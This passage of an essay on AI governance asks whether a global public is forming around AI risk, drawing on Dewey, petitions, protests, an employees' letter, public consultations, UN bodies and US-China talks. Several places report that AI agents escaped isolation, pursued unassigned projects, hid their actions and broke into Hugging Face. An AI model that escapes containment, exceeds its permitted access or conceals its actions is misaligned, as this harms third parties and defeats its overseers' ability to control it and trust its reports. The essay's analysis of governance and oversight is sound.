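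Unlike Australia in 1973, California has authority over the place where the danger originates. OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, so a Californian judge can give it orders. If the lawsuit makes testing safer, developers in Paris and Nairobi who use Hugging Face will benefit along with Californians. But their benefit depends on where OpenAI happens to be, and they cannot vote for California's attorney general. If Bonta settled on terms that protected Californians' data and ignored theirs, they would have to hope that another government took up the matter. A Californian court could also do little about a similar test by a company in Shanghai.

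### Does a catastrophe that has not happened count?

Dewey's examples of consequences, from blood feuds to railway rates, were already affecting people. No AI system has yet escaped human control and killed or subjugated everyone, so one can doubt whether that outcome is a consequence of anything yet.

One answer is that living under a risk is itself an effect, as it was for the neighbours of the border power station. If training a powerful system creates a real chance of disaster, the developer imposes that chance on outsiders immediately. In July, agents escaped their isolation, worked together on projects nobody had assigned and tried to hide what they had done, which makes the possibility of disaster less abstract. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more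 capable.

Sceptics can accept all these facts and draw a more limited conclusion. The agents were trying to pass a test, and an ordinary company shut them out. Human control would end only after several further steps, and nobody has observed the later ones. Sceptics also point to past alarms about technology. The Center for Data Innovation (2023), a think tank, describes a cycle in which fears rise, peak and fade as people get used to an invention, and recalls predictions that records would make live concerts redundant.

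That history is a good reason not to treat public alarm as proof of danger. But the alarms about fallout and CFCs were largely justified, and they faded because governments acted. From outside, a cycle of fear looks much the same whether the danger was imaginary or was dealt with.

Ananny objects for a different reason, urging people to reject the claim that generative AI is both an existential threat and a problem only technologists can manage. But someone can accept the first half of that claim without the second, and anyone who thinks the threat is real has more reason not to leave it to the companies creating it.

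Limited escapes of AI agents from control are already a consequence in Dewey's sense, because one has harmed an outsider. Human extinction is still a forecast, like nuclear war and unlike fallout. Dewey's definition can include a forecast, because it depends on whether people think the effects need control. But people have no common measurement for settling arguments about a forecast. They may not need to settle every argument to support the same controls. Someone in Toronto who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten and someone in Seoul who thinks it negligible could both want investigators to have a right of entry to AI laboratories, if only because of what happened to Hugging Face.

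## Attempts to organise people across borders around AI risk

If people in Toronto and Seoul both want investigators to have access to AI laboratories, they still need a way to act together and somebody in power who has to listen. Since 2023, campaigners, researchers and employees of AI companies have done a good deal of organising around AI risk but have gained very little authority.

### Appeals from prominent people

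On 22 September 2025 Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines in a speech at the UN General Assembly. Its supporters want governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what nobody may do with AI and how to enforce the ban. They include the Nigerian group Media Rights Agenda (*MRA Joins Global Call for International Agreement to Check ‘Unprecedented Dangers’*). The organisers presented the list of signatories as evidence that concern had spread from AI scientists to economists, diplomats and human rights leaders (*Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*, 2025).

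More than 300 people and 90 organisations have now signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They come from both sides of the Taiwan Strait and include Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The Chinese developer Z.ai has also signed, as have groups from Gambia, Nepal and Bangladesh. But the call invites signatures only from people and organisations "of significant standing or achievement", so ordinary members of the public cannot join. In this respect it resembles Linus Pauling's petition of scientists against nuclear testing more than the one that Tokyo housewives carried from door to door.

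The organisers argue, much as Beck did, that even rival governments share an interest in avoiding disasters that would cross their borders. They give examples of possible red lines, such as never letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, but do not endorse any of them. This made it easier for people who disagree to sign, but it left the hard choices to governments. By early December 2026, less than a month before the deadline, governments had reached no such agreement.

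A month after Ressa's speech, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement that anyone could sign. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably, and there was "strong public buy-in". The statement had more than 800 signatories at its launch on 22 October, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). The number passed 50,000 within weeks, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, and the Future of Life Institute website later showed 134,015. By comparison, the Japanese petition against hydrogen bombs gathered more than 30 million signatures in one country in little over a year.

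The early signatories disagreed about almost everything else. They included Steve Bannon, President Trump's former chief strategist; Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser; and Beatrice Fihn, who led the campaign to ban nuclear weapons when it won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The condition about public buy-in would give the public something like a veto, but the statement does not specify which public must agree, or how anyone would know that it had. Alongside the statement, the institute released a poll of Americans in which 64 per cent of respondents thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. Yet the institute's director, Anthony Aguirre, complained that no developer "has been asking humanity if this is OK. We did" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).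 If Americans later changed their minds and Indonesians did not, the statement would give no guidance on whether to lift the ban.

The signatories also did not say who should impose it. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the institute's 2023 letter, which asked for a six-month pause in advanced AI research, made headlines but did not slow the industry. Companies also kept building stronger systems after the 2025 statement.

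### Marches in London and San Francisco

The best-known protest group, PauseAI, started in the Netherlands in 2023. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that two people came to its first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office. In May 2024 its supporters held small demonstrations in thirteen countries on the same day, before governments met in Seoul to discuss AI safety. More than 300 people marched through London on 28 February 2026, in what PauseAI (2026) called the largest protest yet to focus specifically on AI. Nearly 200 people marched in San Francisco the following month, according to Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026).

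In September 2026, after news of AI agents breaking into companies and warnings of human extinction, tens of thousands of people signed up to the British campaign within days. Signing up takes little effort, and far fewer people joined protests. That same week, Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen protesters outside a large technology conference. Estimates of attendance at a London march in November ranged from hundreds, in *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* by the Turkish state news agency Anadolu, to around 1,000, in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). Hundreds more marched there on 5 December. The highest estimate for any of these protests is about a thousandth of the crowd that demonstrated against nuclear weapons in New York in June 1982.

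The protesters have mostly taken their demands to nearby companies or their own governments. In San Francisco in March, they wanted each leading company to stop if all the others did. Americans who protested across the country in October wanted Congress to act, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026), while British marchers went to Downing Street. These demands make sense because they are addressed to the people most likely to listen, but they do not bring British and American protesters into a common organisation that makes decisions.

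The protesters also want different things. In Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, tells a London crowd that its members disagree about much but have all concluded that AI should slow down. Pull The Plug's *Let People Control AI*, from the British group that co-organised the December march, complains of surveillance, copyright theft and the environmental damage done by data centres. Building a data centre in Norway instead of Kent might satisfy someone who objects to the Kent site, but it would do nothing for someone who fears extinction. The two can march together, but an offer to meet only one of their demands could divide them.

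### A letter from inside the companies

Employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that its capabilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They wrote that no company or country could easily slow down unless its rivals did too. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

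By that evening, 1,134 people had signed, according to a saved copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). All but 18 worked for four American companies: Anthropic (533), OpenAI (330), Google (191) and Meta (62). The total had reached 1,324 by early August (Willison, 2026), and Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) lists the French developer Mistral and Hugging Face among the employers. The signers took part as members of a profession based largely in California, though they may well have come from many countries.

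In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi reproduces a rough estimate that about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed the letter, compared with 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Senior people were much more likely to sign, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Nearly a quarter of the signers on the first evening were anonymous, which suggests that some employees still thought it risky to sign by name.

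In Dewey's terms, the signers are parties to the transaction, because they build the systems whose effects fall on others. They have a real stake in safety, since an engineer at OpenAI would not survive a catastrophe that killed everyone else. But they also have other interests, because a rule that slowed every company equally would let each one slow down without falling behind its competitors, and might also protect them all from new ones. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped to shape the wording, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the result.

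The letter is still valuable to people outside the companies, because employees can see things about unreleased systems that nobody else can. Outsiders also have more reason to believe people who profit from a technology when they warn about it than when they praise it. But Dewey did not want experts to decide what should follow from their warnings, and the letter leaves that open. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signers disagree with one another. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they want the option to slow down later, not a pause now.

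Nate Soares, who runs a research institute in Berkeley that has long warned of human extinction from AI, thought the letter's wording was far too mild. Soares wrote that engineers who disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing would close it. But a blunter letter would probably have drawn far fewer signatures from people inside the companies.

In September, the lawmakers behind what they called the three strongest state AI safety laws in the United States sent the companies a letter asking them to pace development together until safety work caught up (New York State Assembly, 2026). The lawmakers were taking up the employees' cause, but their request was not binding.

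AI workers have also organised over military use of AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand people at the two companies urged their employers to resist pressure from the American military to loosen limits on how it uses AI. This looks like the beginning of a professional public, whose members share an employer or a trade and can easily recognise one another.

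### Feedback and control

A company can ask the public for help without giving up any power. At a computer security conference in Las Vegas in August 2023, AI developers let visitors try to make their chatbots misbehave. Some researchers call the temporary groups that form around such tests "experimental publics". Visitors can find faults that engineers would miss, and they may come away with strong opinions about who should control the technology. But the developers still choose which faults to fix. People share control only if they can change a company's decision, or at least oblige it to explain why it went ahead.

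Most attempts to consult people across borders have only gathered feedback. The Collective Intelligence Project, an American non-profit, runs Global Dialogues, in which about a thousand people from some 70 countries answer questions about AI online and vote on one another's answers. The series reaches many more countries than the marches have, and participants learn what strangers think. But it leaves out people without internet access, and it is closer to a survey than to the weeks of discussion in the Global Assembly on the climate. No developer or government has agreed to be bound by the results.

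In *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*, Gardels reproduces Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore's survey of companies' own experiments in consulting the public. In 2022 Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in small online groups to discuss harassment in its virtual reality service. It later held two smaller forums on generative AI. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project drew up principles for an AI model from the views of about 1,000 Americans, and a model trained on those principles was in some respects less biased than the standard one. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 of its users in 159 countries within a week.

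The size of these samples does not make them representative. Anthropic's 81,000 respondents were customers who chose to answer, so they would not have included a translator who had lost work to AI and refused to use it. The consultations also did not change who makes the decisions. Landemore observes that a small internal team, advised by a few outside experts, wrote the new constitution Anthropic published for its models in January 2026. She had advised OpenAI on a programme that paid ten teams to design ways of consulting the public, and she thinks the company could have supported far more.

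Landemore proposes a global deliberation in three stages:

1. **Within months,** AI models would ask huge numbers of people what they want the technology to do and never do, and produce an interim draft that showed where regions disagree.
2. **Somewhat later,** people would discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems moderating, and correct it.
3. **Over several years,** local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, would send their conclusions to a global assembly, which could approve, amend or replace the earlier text.

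The plan's main strength is that it would produce something useful even if time ran out. Landemore also acknowledges a weakness in the first stage, citing an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 AI models with surveys of people in 88 countries. It found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average person's and showed less moral diversity than exists in the world. People in the later stages could correct such distortions.

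Landemore wants the heads of AI companies to start the process, because no government can reach a billion people directly. This creates a harder problem, because the companies would own the channel through which people judged them, much as if France had run the inquiry into its own fallout. She asks for an independent record, which would make it harder to misreport the answers, but a company could still publish them accurately and ignore them. To share control, the company would have to make a promise in advance, such as not to release a certain kind of system if the assembly objected.

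### The United Nations, Washington and Beijing

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025, a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve as individuals and summarise the evidence every year without telling governments what to do. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments at which companies, researchers and campaigners can also speak. The Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Neither body deals with military AI or can give orders.

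The panel could still help a public to form, because it can establish facts that people in different countries have reason to trust. But a teacher in Suva who thought the panel had overlooked something would have to raise it with the government of Fiji. That government has one vote in the Assembly, the same as the United States, which gives Fijians more say than they had over French nuclear tests in 1966. But the vote is on who sits on the panel, and no AI developer has to obey the panel.

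The American and Chinese governments have authority over the companies that build most of the strongest AI systems. In September 2026 the US government announced that the two countries would hold regular talks on AI and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese government, in its account, stressed keeping AI under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this.

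A channel for incidents could matter a great deal if agents escaped from a laboratory in one country and attacked computers in the other. Rivals also find this kind of cooperation easiest, as with the treaty on reporting nuclear accidents that followed Chernobyl. But only the American leader can be voted out in a free election, and about four-fifths of the world's people live in neither country. The UN bodies are accountable to nearly all states, rather than just two, but have much less power.

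### One public forming, or several with a common topic

A hopeful observer could see these efforts as the start of a global public. PauseAI's protests in London grew from two people in 2023 to several hundred in 2026, and the red lines call has Chinese, Taiwanese and American signatories. The movement's small size need not count against it. In early 1958, opponents of nuclear testing had Pauling's petition and many local groups worried about milk, and five years later three governments stopped the tests that most worried these opponents. Marres's theory also gives reason to expect a public here, since no existing institution can settle the problem.

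The opposing view is that separate national and professional publics are forming and happen to be discussing the same thing. *Public(s)-in-the-Loop* (Shen, Cabrera and colleagues, 2020), a short paper on the use of algorithms in public policy, draws on Dewey and others to argue that publics are plural and often compete. British marchers want British laws, American marchers want an act of Congress, and the engineers want help from Washington. On this view, the groups' failure to merge is not a problem, because each has its own reasons to organise and its own officials to press.

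If a global public were forming, people in one country would campaign over harm done to people in another. British marchers might demand compensation for a clinic in Nairobi after an attack by an American company's AI agents. National branches would also accept joint decisions that went against them. The international school strike movement failed a test of this kind when its German branch broke with it over the war in Gaza. AI campaigners have hardly faced such a test yet.

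The evidence so far fits separate publics better than a single global one. The main exception is a fairly small network of scientists and campaigners who sign one another's appeals and speak at one another's events. PauseAI signed the red lines call, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, who also signed the employees' letter. This network gives the separate publics a common vocabulary and could help them join up after a worse incident. For now, its members talk about humanity as a whole, but relatively few people voice their own views through it.

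### Whether governments could manage without a public

It may not matter much for safety whether a global public forms. Dean Ball, an OpenAI strategist who signed the July letter, wrote that the United States and China could begin coordinating the pace of AI on their own and that other countries would follow. Only a few companies can build the strongest systems, and governments can already stop them. Nolan reports that in the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with American export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its models. Governments did this without a global public asking for it, and they protected the ozone layer in much the same way. If AI is moving as fast as its developers think, there is not enough time to spend decades building a worldwide movement first.

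This is a strong argument that governments have the means, but a weaker one that they will use them. American officials imposed those restrictions with few clear rules, and each government has reason to fear that the other will cheat or pull ahead. Public pressure at home could make leaders more willing to accept an agreement, as worry about fallout did before the 1963 test ban, but the movements behind that pressure could remain national.

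An agreement that prevented an AI catastrophe could still be unfair to people who had no part in negotiating it. Slower AI development might delay a medicine for a patient in Lagos and protect a clerk's job in Manila, and people in both cities could reasonably disagree about how much danger to accept for faster progress. The US and Chinese governments could also choose a pace that kept everyone else permanently behind. For people who fear concentrated power more than losing control of AI, an agreement between the two strongest governments might be part of the danger.

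Jason Wolfe, another OpenAI employee who signed, argued that democratic processes should decide the pace of AI, which they can't do unless the public and policymakers know what the companies are doing. If those processes are American, they would still exclude people in other countries, such as the patient in Lagos. There is also no way to hold a world vote, and someone who expects a disaster within two years has good reason not to wait for one.

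Governments could act first and still give the people affected more of a say than they have now. The United States and China could publish the reports that pass through their incident channel, set an end date for any limits they agree on, and hear objections from other countries before renewing those limits. The Espoo Convention gives people who live near a foreign power station a similar hearing. Neither government has announced any such measures.
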